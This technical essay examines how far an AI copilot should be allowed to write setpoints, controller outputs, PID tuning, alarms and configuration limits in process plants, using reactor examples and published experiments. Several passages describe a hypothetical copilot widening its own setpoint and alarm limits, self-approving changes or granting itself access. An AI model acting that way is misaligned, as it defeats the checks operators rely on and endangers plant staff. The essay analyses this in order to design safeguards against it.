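In process plants, the closest precedent for a copilot that changes setpoints is model predictive control (MPC). Engineers normally give an MPC a high and a low limit for each setpoint it may move, and the controllers beneath it can hold their own limits. MPC's long use shows that software can be trusted with setpoints within such limits. However, engineers can test an MPC's numerical model against plant data before they switch it on, and it is harder to test in advance how a language model will respond to every request an operator might type.

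The cooling of Google's data centres is a well-known example of machine learning in the same role. From 2016 an AI system recommended cooling settings to operators, who found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a successor that acted directly. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy different actions would use, and chose the best action that met its safety constraints.

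Google enforced those constraints in two places. The AI system checked each action against a list written by the data centre operators, and the local control system checked it again before carrying it out. Operators could take back control at any time. Google also deliberately gave up some energy savings by keeping the system to a narrow range of conditions. Savings still averaged around 30%, up from 12% when direct control began nine months earlier.

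DeepMind and Google later tried a similar method at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, on the chiller plants that supply cold water for air conditioning. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, alternated daily between the AI system and the buildings' conventional controls for three months. The AI system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are smaller than Google's 30% but come from a fairer comparison, because the conventional controls ran during the same season and engineers had tuned them first, whereas Google's figure compares the AI system with the data centres' own past performance. The Uptime Institute warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that such reported savings are not always directly comparable and may not predict what another site will save.

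The limits in the chiller experiments are more informative for a process plant than the savings. The AI system had 59 constraints on its own actions, such as the range of a setpoint, and could guarantee all of them by never considering an action that broke one. Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, which the system could only predict and occasionally got wrong, as did the conventional controls. The example reactor has the same problem, because a limit can guarantee that nobody sets a target above 155 °C, but not that the temperature stays below 160 °C.

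The building management system also checked each action and could modify it before passing it to the equipment. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and no action satisfied them all. When the AI system had no safe action, it handed control back to the conventional rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

At least one language-model product also writes setpoints. *AI Generated Control Change*, from the industrial automation software company Kelvin, explains how an operator can type a request such as "change motor speed setpoint to 50rpm on PCP #01". The software shows the current and proposed values, and the operator clicks to confirm. One request can cover several machines, such as pumps 1 to 5.

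The instructions include no limit on the value, so the operator's confirmation is the only check they describe. Seeing the old and new values together should help the operator catch a slip such as 500 instead of 50. It helps less when 50 is wrong for one pump out of five, or when the operator has stopped reading requests closely after confirming twenty sensible ones that morning. Limits in the pump controllers would apply however carefully the operator read the request.

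### The sodium hydroxide setpoint at Oldsmar

On February 5, 2021, someone raised the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, or lye, at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, from about 100 parts per million to 11,100, according to the sheriff's account in Good Morning America's *Florida city's water treatment system hacked*. The plant adds small amounts of lye to control the water's acidity.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021) described two remote logins on the same day. The first, at 8:00 a.m., was brief and did not cause concern because supervisors often logged in remotely. At 1:30 p.m., an operator watched a remote user open the controls for sodium hydroxide and raise the level. The session lasted three to five minutes, and the operator immediately put the level back. CISA's *Compromise of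 U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021) attributed the change to unidentified intruders. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) reported a statement by the city manager, Al Braithwaite, that alarms on the water's acidity would have alerted staff if the operator had missed the change.

Two years later Braithwaite told a conference that there had been no attack. He said the employee who reported the change had probably caused it by accident while "banging on his keyboard", according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). The FBI said it "was not able to confirm" a targeted intrusion, which does not confirm an accident, and the sheriff's office said in April 2023 that its investigation was still open. Because the intrusion is unproven, Oldsmar is weak evidence about how attackers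 behave.

Oldsmar is better evidence about setpoints, because the control system accepted 11,100 parts per million regardless of who entered it. The engineering website Instrumentation Tools reproduces a recommendation from the *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices*, a list for people who program industrial controllers. The recommendation cites Oldsmar as a plant that accepted a physically impossible value, and advises engineers to put limits on such values in the controller's code rather than in the operator screen where possible. It also describes the value as thousands of times the normal need, which does not match the sheriff's figures. In *It's Out Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), the security specialist Dale Peterson, who helped organise the list, wrote that a range check in the controller would "certainly" have prevented the command.

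Capping the setpoint at 200 parts per million would have blocked the change to 11,100, as long as whoever entered it could not also raise the cap. The controller would have rejected that value whether it came from an intruder, a careless employee, or a copilot that misread 111.00 as 11,100. It would still have accepted a change to 190, leaving the plant to depend on its operator and its acidity alarms. CISA also recommended physical limits, such as a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, which work even if someone has taken over the whole control system.

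The write at Oldsmar changed a setpoint, so by type it belongs to the first tier. But nobody had reviewed 11,100 parts per million as an acceptable target, so the argument for ranking setpoint changes lowest does not apply. A plant that has no limits on a setpoint should treat a copilot's write to that setpoint as a third-tier change and require an engineer's approval.

### Writing the output directly

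Software can also bypass the setpoint and write the controller's output, which sets how far the coolant valve opens in the example reactor. This removes the PID calculation from the loop, so it is a bigger step than writing the setpoint, even though both are numbers on the same faceplate.

Suppose the copilot puts the reactor's controller in manual mode and sets the valve to 40%. A rise in feed flow then warms the reactor by 1 °C a minute. In automatic mode, the controller would have opened the valve about 9 percentage points further by the time the temperature had risen 3 °C. In manual mode, the valve stays at 40% until the copilot or an operator moves it. If the copilot has lost its connection and no one steps in, the reactor sets off the alarm after 15 minutes and trips after 30, or sooner if the reaction speeds up as the reactor warms.

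Limits on the output offer less protection than limits on the setpoint, because the engineers reviewed a range of temperatures rather than valve positions. A valve 35% open might hold the reactor at 150 °C in winter but let it pass 160 °C in summer, when the cooling water is warmer. The output limits may also be inactive, since Rockwell Automation's *PPID clamping, rate of change, and scaling limits* describes options that skip the output's range and rate limits when the controller is in manual mode.

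Vyas and Mercangöz tested a language model in this role in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025). The model set the power of two small laboratory heaters to hold their average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, against 0.76 for a PID controller. In a simulation, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21. The paper calls this performance similar to PID control, which is generous, especially for the simulation.

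On the real equipment, the model took 34 seconds on average to choose an action, and once took 73 seconds. The heaters stayed at their old settings while it did so, and the temperatures had changed by the time it answered. It also made mistakes in physics, such as giving both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-3.5 and would probably make fewer such mistakes, but even a faster and more accurate model would leave the heaters uncorrected between its writes.

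The experiment also enforced its limits in the wrong place for a plant, inside the same AI software that chose the power. A validation agent checked that the proposed power was between 0 and 0.3 watts, and a second agent prompted the model to try again if it was not. A fault in that software could have affected both the choice and the check.

Direct control by AI has also worked in a full-size plant. In early 2022, Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning software ran a distillation column for 35 days at a Japanese chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials, and the company adopted it for regular use the following year. Existing automatic control had worked poorly on this column, and experienced operators had been adjusting its valves by hand. Because the software replaced manual control rather than a working PID loop, the case for using it is stronger here than in the example reactor.

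Even with that success, output writes belong above the lowest tier. Software that continuously sets the output is doing the work of the control program, so a plant should review it as it would a new program, under the fourth-tier rules. Single output changes are more ordinary, since operators make them whenever a loop is in manual mode. A copilot could reasonably make one at an operator's request, if the operator stays to watch the result and can take over.

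Operators need to change setpoints, outputs and modes in their normal work, so a control system may protect all three with the same key. Before a plant gives a copilot permission to write setpoints, its staff should check whether the same account can also put the controller in manual mode and move the valve.

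## Changes to controller tuning

A setpoint write changes the reactor controller's target, while a tuning write changes how the controller reacts when the temperature leaves that target. An error in the gain has its largest effect during the largest disturbances. If a copilot wrongly doubles the gain from 2 to 4, the proportional term opens the valve 2 points too far when the reactor is 1 °C too hot, and 20 points too far when it is 10 °C too hot. By contrast, if the copilot sets the target 3 °C too high at a gain of 2, the proportional term closes the valve 6 points too far whatever the reactor's temperature.

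### When the reactor loop starts to oscillate

Control loops can oscillate because their corrections arrive late. Engineers often describe a slow process by its process gain (how far the temperature eventually moves for each point of valve movement), its time constant (how long the temperature takes to cover about 63% of that distance once it starts moving) and its dead time (how long it takes to start moving). Suppose each extra point of valve opening eventually cools the example reactor by 1 °C, so the process gain is 1. The time constant is 10 minutes and the dead time is 2 minutes. The controller uses only its proportional term, to keep the calculation short.

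Now suppose the temperature is swinging in a regular wave. The valve follows the temperature, but the cooling takes effect later. If the delay amounts to half a cycle, the extra cooling pushes hardest when the reactor is already at its coldest, and the valve feeds the swing instead of damping it. This happens at the frequency ω, in radians per minute, that satisfies

2ω + arctan(10ω) = π

Here 2ω is the lag from the dead time and arctan(10ω) is the lag from the time constant. The solution is ω ≈ 0.84, a period of about 7.4 minutes. At that frequency the reactor's slow response shrinks the wave by a factor of √(1 + (10ω)²), or about 8.5. A controller gain of 8.5 exactly makes up the loss, so the oscillation continues at a constant size. It dies out at lower gains and grows at higher ones. Including the integral time of 10 minutes and derivative time of 1 minute lowers the gain limit only slightly,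 to about 8.2.

The controller gain and the process gain multiply each other around the loop, so stability depends on their product:

| Controller gain | Process gain at which the loop becomes unstable |
|---|---|
| 2 (the present setting) | 4.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.4 |
| 8.5 | 1.0 |

The process gain can change considerably in normal production. At a low feed rate the reactor needs little coolant, and an extra point of valve opening usually has a larger effect. If the process gain rises to 2.2, a controller gain of 4 gives a product of 8.8, which is above the limit of 8.5, and the loop is unstable. Each swing is about 10% larger than the one before, so the oscillation doubles in size in just under an hour. If the dead time grows from 2 to 4 minutes, perhaps because of a slower sensor, the limit falls to about 4.6.

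A gain cap of 4 is thus safe for the reactor as it runs today but unsafe at low feed, so a fixed gain limit does not guarantee stability when operating conditions change. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated distillation column, where a controller with gains fixed for one feed rate did not carry over to feeds 20% higher or lower.

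Gains can also be too low. Suppose a disturbance would heat the reactor by 20 °C if the valve did not move. With proportional control alone and a gain of 2, the temperature settles 6.7 °C above target, inside the operating envelope. With a gain of 0.2, it settles 16.7 °C above target, past the high alarm. An integral term would eventually bring the temperature back to target, but slowly, because the standard PID formula multiplies that term by the gain too. In some strongly heat-producing reactors, the temperature runs away unless the controller reacts strongly enough.

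### Effects that arrive late

An operator who watches a steady reactor for ten minutes after a tuning write may learn almost nothing about the new gain, because there is no error for it to act on. Even if the new gain makes the loop unstable from the start, the instability takes time to become visible. At a gain of 9, a ripple of 0.1 °C would take about three hours to grow into a swing of 4 °C.

A controller gain that is stable today but leaves little margin is harder to catch. Suppose the copilot raises the gain to 4 during a month of full production. The reactor recovers faster from small disturbances, and the change looks like a success. Six weeks later, the plant cuts its feed rate, the process gain rises, and the temperature begins to swing. The operators will look first at the feed rate because it changed that day.

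To make the effect of the new tuning visible, an engineer could move the setpoint by 2 °C after the write and watch the response. But this only tests the tuning under that day's conditions. A gain of 4 would pass at full feed, but the test wouldn't show how it performs at low feed.

### Gain settings in a Rockwell Automation controller

The PPID block, the built-in PID instruction in some of Rockwell Automation's controllers, places almost no limits on tuning. Each of its three gains can be any number from zero to the largest the controller can store, and only a negative value raises a configuration error. The block keeps setpoints between high and low limits that engineers choose, and can restrict how fast setpoints change, but it has no equivalent settings for gains. Engineers who want a maximum gain have to add that check to the plant's own control logic.

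By default, the block also smooths gain changes. On each cycle it calculates a change in output and adds it to the previous output, so a new proportional gain multiplies only later changes in the error. If the reactor is 2 °C too hot when the gain goes from 2 to 6, smoothing prevents the valve from opening another 8 points at once. This is sensible because a sudden valve movement could upset the process, but it also removes the one immediate sign that someone has changed the tuning.

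Several neighbouring settings can do more damage than the gains. One of them, the bit Cfg_CtrlAction, sets the direction of control. In the example reactor, the output needs to rise when the temperature rises. With the bit reversed, the controller would close the coolant valve as the reactor heated up, and at the present tuning a small rise in temperature would double about every four minutes. Both values of the bit are valid, so the block reports no error. Nobody ordinarily needs to change this bit on a running plant, and a copilot with permission to tune should not be able to change it.

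Another bit selects dependent or independent gains and defaults to independent. The reactor's settings are in the dependent form, so the loop would be unstable if a copilot copied them into a block left on that default.

The deadband is a more ordinary setting with a similar danger. Engineers use it to keep the valve from reacting to trivial errors, and by default the output does not move while the temperature is inside the band. The block accepts a deadband of any positive size. With a deadband of 20 °C, the controller would not move the valve until the reactor reached 170 °C, which is past the high alarm. The block also accepts any interval between PID calculations up to about 25 days.

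### Ways to bound tuning writes

The simplest bound is an allowed range for each gain, but the range has to be safe under the worst expected operating conditions. If the process gain can reach 2.2, the loop is stable up to a controller gain of about 3.9. Halving that limit to allow for model error gives 1.9, slightly below the reactor controller's current gain. A range that is safe under all those conditions would therefore prevent the copilot from making the controller faster.

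Separate ranges for gain and integral time also allow bad combinations. In the example reactor, an integral time of 1 minute is just stable with a gain of 1 and unstable with a gain of 2. A copilot could keep both values within their ranges and still make the loop oscillate.

Approved sets of gains deal with both problems. Engineers test each set in advance for one operating region, a practice called gain scheduling. For the example reactor, they might approve a controller gain of 4 at high feed, where the process gain is 0.5, 2 in normal production, and 0.9 at low feed, where the process gain is 2.2. The controller should choose the region from the measured feed rate, because a copilot that picked the high-feed set at low feed would bring the product of the two gains back to 8.8 and make the loop unstable. The copilot could still choose between sets within the current region, such as a gentle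 one and a fast one.

If a copilot is allowed to propose new tuning values, they need a stability check before the controller accepts them. *UQ-ACE* (Guerrero, González and Rojas, 2026) describes one that uses no language model. The method uses records of the running loop to estimate a set of models that could plausibly describe the process. It allows a trial of new settings only if the loop would be stable in a large enough share of those models. It also looks for the smallest change from the present settings that meets the performance target. In simulations of a compressor, the method found acceptable settings in a few trials and prevented trials of unstable ones.

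Checking a tuning change against many models can catch problems that a single model would miss. A controller gain of 4 would pass a check that assumed a process gain of 1, but could fail one that included models with a process gain of 2.2. The type of test also affects which bad gains are caught. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) combines limits on the gains with a mathematical stability test and a short simulation. The mathematical test covers only the proportional and integral gains, so a bad derivative gain has to be caught by the simulation or later testing.

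A plant can also have its control system restore the old tuning values automatically if the loop misbehaves. The logic might restore them when the temperature has crossed the target by more than 2 °C in both directions three times within half an hour. It should run in the DCS so that it works even if the copilot loses its connection. It also has to save the old values before the write, because plants' historical records often leave out the controller gains, as Guerrero and colleagues point out. An automatic return that stays active for only a day gives no protection against a disturbance that arrives six weeks later.

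### The case for letting a language model adjust parameters

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) take a more favourable view of this kind of authority. They compare several ways of connecting a language model to a physical system, including direct control of the actuators. They prefer to leave a certified controller in charge of the fast loop and have the model occasionally adjust the controller's parameters, which they call the best trade-off between guarantee and capability. The model can respond to instructions and circumstances that no formula anticipated, and if it is slow or fails to answer, the controller keeps running with its last parameters.

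In the laboratory heater experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz, the heaters had no correction while the language model was deciding what to do. A copilot that only tunes the controller leaves the PID calculation running the whole time.

The survey's argument depends on three conditions, however. The loop must be input-to-state stable when its parameters are right, which means that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation. The model's errors must be bounded, at least with a known probability. Every update must pass through a filter before it takes effect. Under these conditions, a bounded error in the parameters causes a bounded error in the controller's output, which the loop handles like any other disturbance.

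Du and Chan present this as a design template, not as a theorem, and acknowledge that the limit on the model's errors does not yet exist. They call finding such a limit "the single most important open theoretical problem in the field". A language model can be confident and wrong, so its confidence is a poor guide to its error rate. Du and Chan also note that researchers have hardly analysed what happens to stability when a model switches a controller between modes.

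The template also has a problem with gains. The survey's parameters include both setpoints and gains, and the reasoning works well for setpoints. For example, a target 3 °C too high shifts the proportional term by 6 points and no more. But the effect of a wrong gain depends on how far the temperature has already strayed, so the disturbance from the model's mistake is limited only if the temperature is limited, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. The ends of the valve's travel do cap the disturbance, but that cap doesn't keep the reactor under control if the valve is swinging between fully open and fully closed.

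Approved gain sets can make up for the missing limit. If engineers have shown that every set is stable throughout its region, a wrong choice reduces performance somewhat but leaves the loop stable, however poor the model's reasoning. The controller should also keep each set for a minimum time, because rapid switching between individually stable sets can make a loop unstable. The survey's case is convincing with those restrictions, but much weaker for a copilot that can write any value to any gain. The survey's examples of this arrangement come from road vehicles and a ship, not process plants.

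### Experiments with language models as tuners

*When control meets large language models* (2026) distinguishes offline tuning, in which a model suggests gains from a description of the plant, from online tuning, in which it monitors the plant's response and keeps adjusting the gains. An engineer can enter offline suggestions by hand, so a copilot used only for offline tuning needs no write permission. A copilot that tunes online without a person entering the changes needs standing write permission.

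Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for the example reactor in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*. They simulated 200 processes, each starting with deliberately poor tuning. Half were described by a gain, a time constant and a dead time, like the reactor, and the other half also had a second time constant. The language model received measurements of the response, such as overshoot and settling time, and proposed new gains. It then received the result and could try again, up to eight attempts in all. To pass, a response had to settle with less than 15% overshoot and less than 1% remaining error.

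| Model | Passed on the first attempt | Passed within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained for the task | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on tuning examples | 86.5% | 95% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 94% | 95% |

The small model's improvement is striking because it has only 0.6 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card. In the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers gave the lowest possible score to any controller gains that failed a stability test, so a fast response could never make up for instability. On a separate set of 200 processes, the number of passes fell from 109 to 38 as training continued, and the researchers kept the earlier version.

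The failures matter more for write authority. Even the best version left 5% of the loops badly tuned after eight attempts. When Shou and colleagues requested faster control by showing DeepSeek-V4-Flash examples of aggressive tuning, its gains made one process overshoot by 46%, slightly more than the poor tuning they were meant to fix. Only the acceptance test kept those gains out of the controller. A conventional tuning formula also produced less accumulated error than either of the large models in all four cases the paper examines closely, although the formula needs a process model, which a real plant may not have.

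Stronger language models would probably pass more often. The simulations also left out valve limits, sensor noise and changes in the process, and the paper states that its results do not establish readiness for a plant. Language models may handle noise and drift particularly badly. Shou and colleagues describe an earlier water-tank experiment in which a language model could not control the level directly but improved the response by adjusting a PID controller's gains. Its adjustments became irregular when the sensor drifted.

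*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models to tune a physical laboratory machine that winds thin material from one roll to another. Every proposed change first had to pass a simulation in which the motors stayed within their limits, performance improved on the current settings, and the worst error remained acceptable when the simulated machine differed somewhat from the real one. The system also prepared a return to the previous settings. It reduced the typical error by 55.7% for tension and 82.4% for speed. These are good results for the whole system, but they do not show how the language model would have performed without the simulation check.

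*LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC* (Pershing, Stone and colleagues, 2026) relied on a person to approve changes instead. An operator of a small heater rig typed requests in ordinary language, a language model translated them into new settings for a model predictive controller, and the operator accepted or rejected each change with a "y" or "n". When asked to make one temperature respond faster, the language model cut a time constant from 30 to 5 seconds, and the temperature overshot by about 3 °C, compared with 2 to 3 °C under the original tuning. When asked to prevent overshoot, it raised the time constant to 60 seconds, which worked, but it also made several changes that had no effect. Operators may find it hard to judge changes when useful and redundant ones are proposed together.

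The same commands could also change limits. When the operator asked for a heater output between 20% and 70% and a temperature between 38 and 42 °C, the model set both ranges. The heater stayed within its range, but the temperature briefly passed 42 °C because the controller penalized violations of that limit rather than preventing them. Putting tuning and limits behind one approval prompt is convenient on a small rig, but in a plant it would let a copilot with permission only to tune change the limits on its own tuning.

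## Changes to alarms and configuration

On Pershing and colleagues' heater rig, one prompt covered both tuning and limits, but in a process plant the two belong in different tiers. A change to an alarm or a limit alters what happens once something has gone wrong, and until then the change isn't visible in the valve or the temperature.

### What an alarm is for

ISA-18.2, the main American standard on alarm systems, defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". Emerson's *Alarm Management for DeltaV* explains that a signal is not an alarm if the operator can silence it and do nothing else without consequence. The example reactor's high alarm meets the definition because at 165 °C the operator can still cut the feed, and the reactor trips if nobody acts.

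An alarm has several settings that a person or a copilot could write:

| Setting | Example reactor | Effect of a bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 165 °C | Too high, and the warning comes late; too low, and operators learn to ignore it |
| Priority | Second of four levels | The operator deals with less urgent alarms first |
| Deadband | 1 °C, so the alarm clears below 164 °C | Too small, and the alarm flickers on and off; too large, and it stays on after a recovery, so a second rise brings no new alarm |
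| Delay | 60 seconds above the limit before the alarm sounds | Too long, and the warning comes late or not at all |

The deadband and delay are the starting values for temperature signals in Seqwater's *Alarm and Event Management* (2024), an Australian water utility's engineering standard.

An alarm's priority matters even more when nobody is in the control room. The cryogenic plant for a particle detector at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, notifies staff of critical alarms at any hour but holds non-critical notifications until business hours, according to *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025). If a copilot downgraded a critical alarm there on a Friday evening, staff might not hear about the fault until Monday.

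An alarm can also fail to reach the operator when all four settings are correct. Operators can shelve an alarm, which hides it temporarily, and maintenance staff can take it out of service. Engineers can add logic that suppresses an alarm when it would be meaningless, such as a low-flow alarm on a stopped pump. IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2026), the alarm part of the OPC UA standard, defines methods that connected software can call to shelve or suppress alarms. Calling a method differs from writing a value, so plant staff should check both when they test a copilot's account.

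### The operator's time before the trip

Suppose the reactor's coolant valve sticks and the temperature rises by 1 °C a minute. The operator can stop the rise by cutting the feed, which takes 2 minutes to affect the temperature. The time left for the operator to notice the alarm, work out the cause and act is:

time to act = (trip − alarm limit) / rate of rise − alarm delay − process delay

With the alarm at 165 °C, the reactor takes 15 minutes to get from the alarm limit to the trip. Subtracting the two delays leaves the operator 15 − 1 − 2 = 12 minutes to respond. Suppose a copilot then raises the alarm limit to 178 °C. The write leaves the valve at 40% and the temperature at 150 °C, but the reactor now takes only 2 minutes to get from the alarm limit to the trip. The delays total 3 minutes, so the reactor trips even if the operator cuts the feed as soon as the alarm sounds.

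| Rate of rise | Time to act, alarm at 165 °C | Time to act, alarm at 178 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C a minute | 27 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 °C a minute | 12 minutes | None |
| 2 °C a minute | 4.5 minutes | None |

These figures assume a steady rise. A reaction that gives off heat usually speeds up as it warms, so the real times would be shorter.

The trip still works at 180 °C, but it is now the only effective protection. Before the change, the operator had a chance to act first. The new alarm limit is also 8 °C above the top of the reactor's safe operating limits. If the temperature rose by 1 °C a minute, the reactor would be outside those limits for 9 minutes before anyone got a warning, including the 1-minute alarm delay.

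Changing an alarm's limit can also make its priority wrong. Seqwater sets priority from the severity of the consequences and the time available to respond. If the consequences are major, an alarm that gives operators up to 15 minutes gets the second-highest of four priorities, and one that gives them a minute gets the highest.

### Who may change an alarm

The international counterpart of ISA-18.2 is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (current edition 2022). Under these standards, a plant first writes an alarm philosophy, which sets its rules for alarms. Staff then review every proposed alarm, a process called rationalisation, and record the approved settings and the reasons for them in a master alarm database.

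After that, according to Emerson, every addition, modification or deletion has to go through management of change, and nobody may configure it before approval. The plant can use a lighter review for changes with little effect on operations. Operators can still do some things alone:

| Change | Usual authority |
|---|---|
| Shelving a nuisance alarm | Operator, temporarily and with a record |
| Changing the limit of an operator-set alarm | Operator |
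| Taking an alarm out of service | Maintenance procedure |
| Changing any other limit, priority, deadband or delay | Review before the change |
| Adding logic that suppresses alarms | Engineering design and review |

An operator-set alarm has a limit that the operator may adjust by hand. The OPC Foundation's *Terms*, which relates the vocabulary of IEC 62682 to OPC UA, recommends recording every change to such a limit. IEC 62682 also has a class of highly managed alarms, with separate requirements for shelving them, testing them and taking them out of service. The example reactor's high alarm would be a good candidate for that class.

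Plants differ on which alarm changes need approval. Seqwater lets operators disable nuisance alarms, but requires approval before anyone uses a deadband to filter a noisy signal. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists alarm settings that change from one operator to the next as a common problem, and attributes it to a lack of procedures for managing change.

A copilot should not automatically get the operator's freedom to shelve alarms. An operator who shelves the reactor's high-temperature alarm knows it is off and can watch the temperature instead. If the copilot shelves it, the operator may go on relying on an alarm that will not sound. A plant could reasonably let a copilot shelve an ordinary alarm for a short fixed time at the operator's request, but never a highly managed one.

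### Restoring approved values

Software can compare the alarm settings in the running controllers with the approved ones and write the approved values back. The standards' term for this is enforcement. If the software runs once a day, the 178 °C limit could stay in place for most of a day before the software restores 165 °C.

Enforcement also covers only the settings that the software compares. *Alarm System Auditing and Enforcement*, from the industrial safety company exida, describes an audit function available in DeltaV since version 13.3. The function's standard reports cover an alarm's limit, its priority and whether it is enabled. Comparing every setting requires a fuller export of the configuration. If a copilot lengthened the high alarm's delay from 1 minute to 20, and the temperature rose by 1 °C a minute, the reactor would trip 15 minutes after crossing 165 °C, before the alarm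 sounded. The standard reports would not show the changed delay.

Whether the software detects a change also depends on the reference it uses. One of the DeltaV reports compares the controllers with the configuration database at the engineering station. If someone uploads the running values to that database, both hold 178 °C and the report shows no difference. A separate master alarm database would still hold 165 °C, as long as the copilot could not change it too.

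### Using copilots to clean up alarms

Correcting problem alarms is one of the more useful things a copilot could do, and restricting alarm writes might limit this. Many plants have far too many alarms. In a flood, often defined as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, operators cannot deal with them all and may miss the one that matters. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* reports that a few alarms often account for a large share of the total. Finding and correcting them is slow, data-heavy work that suits software.

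A project at the chemical company Covestro shows how large the task can be. Gustin and Duncan, in *Alarm Management*, described how its site in Baytown, Texas, put the results of a rationalisation into one DeltaV system. It needed 12,903 changes:

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Disable an alarm | 9,995 |
| Change a priority | 2,067 |
| Enable an alarm | 513 |
| Change a limit | 225 |
| Set up a conditional alarm | 103 |

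Making the changes by hand would have taken about six weeks of full-time work. Covestro instead used enforcement software, which wrote nearly all of them to the running controllers. The engineers first ran it in read-only mode, reviewed the list of changes and told operations. They started with a railcar loading area that did not run continuously, then moved to caustic storage, where operators stood by to restart pumps in case something tripped, and then to the rest of the plant. They reported no issues at any stage. The share of time in alarm flood fell from 4.46% to 0.7%, below the 1% that ISA-18.2 recommends, and the number of standing alarms fell from 127 to 55.

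The project is good evidence that software can write thousands of alarm settings to a live plant without upsetting it. It is weaker evidence for letting a copilot choose the settings, because people had already chosen them and the software only copied their choices. Disabling alarms reduces alarm floods whether or not anyone needed the alarms, so the results do not show that every disabled alarm was unnecessary. If 1% of the 9,995 alarms had been disabled by mistake, the plant would have lost about 100 useful alarms and its figures would have looked just as good. A copilot told to reduce the alarm rate could lower it by disabling the reactor's high alarm.

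Recent AI tools mostly leave the decision to people. Emerson's *Meet the Ovation Alarm Insight Agent* (2026) describes a language-model tool for the company's Ovation control system. It finds alarms that flicker, stay on for long periods or duplicate each other, and prepares the evidence for engineers to review. During an alarm flood, it groups the alarms and suggests the likely cause. Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge* reports that Chevron uses Honeywell's AI-based guidance to give operators recommendations. A copilot can do all of this with read access and permission to draft changes.

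The plant has to keep drafting separate from approval. Covestro's software enforced only approved values, but engineers approved them in batches by importing a spreadsheet in which an entry in one column marks a proposed value as approved. A copilot that prepares such a spreadsheet could also fill in that column. The plant should therefore allow only a person to import approvals, or have the software check who is importing the file.

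### Widening a limit and then using it

Configuration also includes the limits on other writes. In controllers that follow the Foundation Fieldbus standard, a PID block applies upper and lower limits and two rate limits to the setpoint before acting on it, as *FOUNDATION fieldbus parameters* explains. The setpoint and these limits are parameters of the same block.

Suppose the example plant's copilot may write both setpoints and configuration, and an operator asks it to run the reactor at 170 °C. The controller's upper setpoint limit is 155 °C, so it does not accept the request. The copilot then makes two writes:

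| Write | Why the system accepts it | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Upper setpoint limit from 155 to 175 °C | The account may change configuration | None |
| Setpoint from 150 to 170 °C | The new setpoint is below the limit | The proportional term closes the coolant valve from 40% to 0% |

The reactor heats up, leaves its operating envelope at 160 °C and sets off the alarm at 165 °C. If the copilot has also raised the alarm limit to 178 °C, the reactor can stay at 170 °C indefinitely, at the edge of its safe operating limits, with no alarm and no trip. This can happen if the copilot treats the limit as an obstacle to its task, even without any bad intention.

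A copilot can also get around other limits if it can edit them. If the controller allows the setpoint to rise by only 0.5 °C a minute, a copilot that can change the rate limit can raise the setpoint at any speed. If the controller's list of permitted modes leaves out manual, a copilot that can edit the list can add manual, switch to it and move the valve directly.

### Ranking authority over limits

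An account that can write only the setpoint can request at most 155 °C, the value of the setpoint limit. If it can also write the limit, it can request any temperature up to the highest limit the system accepts. According to Rockwell Automation's *SP High/Low Limiting*, the upper setpoint limit in one of the company's instructions cannot exceed the top of the measurement range. Under that rule, the example reactor's limit could be raised to 200 °C, which is 20 °C above the trip.

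Changing a limit must require higher authority than changing the value it limits. No account should be able to change a limit meant to restrict it. Giving the two permissions to separate accounts doesn't help if the same copilot can use both accounts.

At each level, authority over whatever constrains a setting should rank above authority over the setting itself. The top of the measurement range constrains the setpoint limit, so authority over the range should rank higher. If enforcement protects an alarm, authority over the master alarm database should rank above authority over the alarm. The same applies to permissions. Fieldbus devices have a parameter called GRANT_DENY, which controls whether host computers can reach a block's operating, tuning and alarm parameters, according to *Resource Block Parameter List, Fieldbus Foundation*. A copilot that could write to GRANT_DENY might be able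 to give itself access to those parameters. The chain of limits has to end at something the copilot cannot change, such as a trip in the separate safety system or the physical size of a valve.

Experiments suggest that a copilot can be useful without authority over limits. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) let a language model adjust the setpoints of a simulated chemical plant's ordinary controllers, but only within validated limits. In its main configuration, the model kept the plant within every hard constraint in all 39 episodes, while the ordinary controllers alone failed in 15. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) let language-model agents change permitted setpoints and start standby pumps in another simulated plant, but not alter trip thresholds. Without an agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended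 in a plant stop. With an agent and a check on its actions, that number fell to between 5 and 8 for three of the four models tested.

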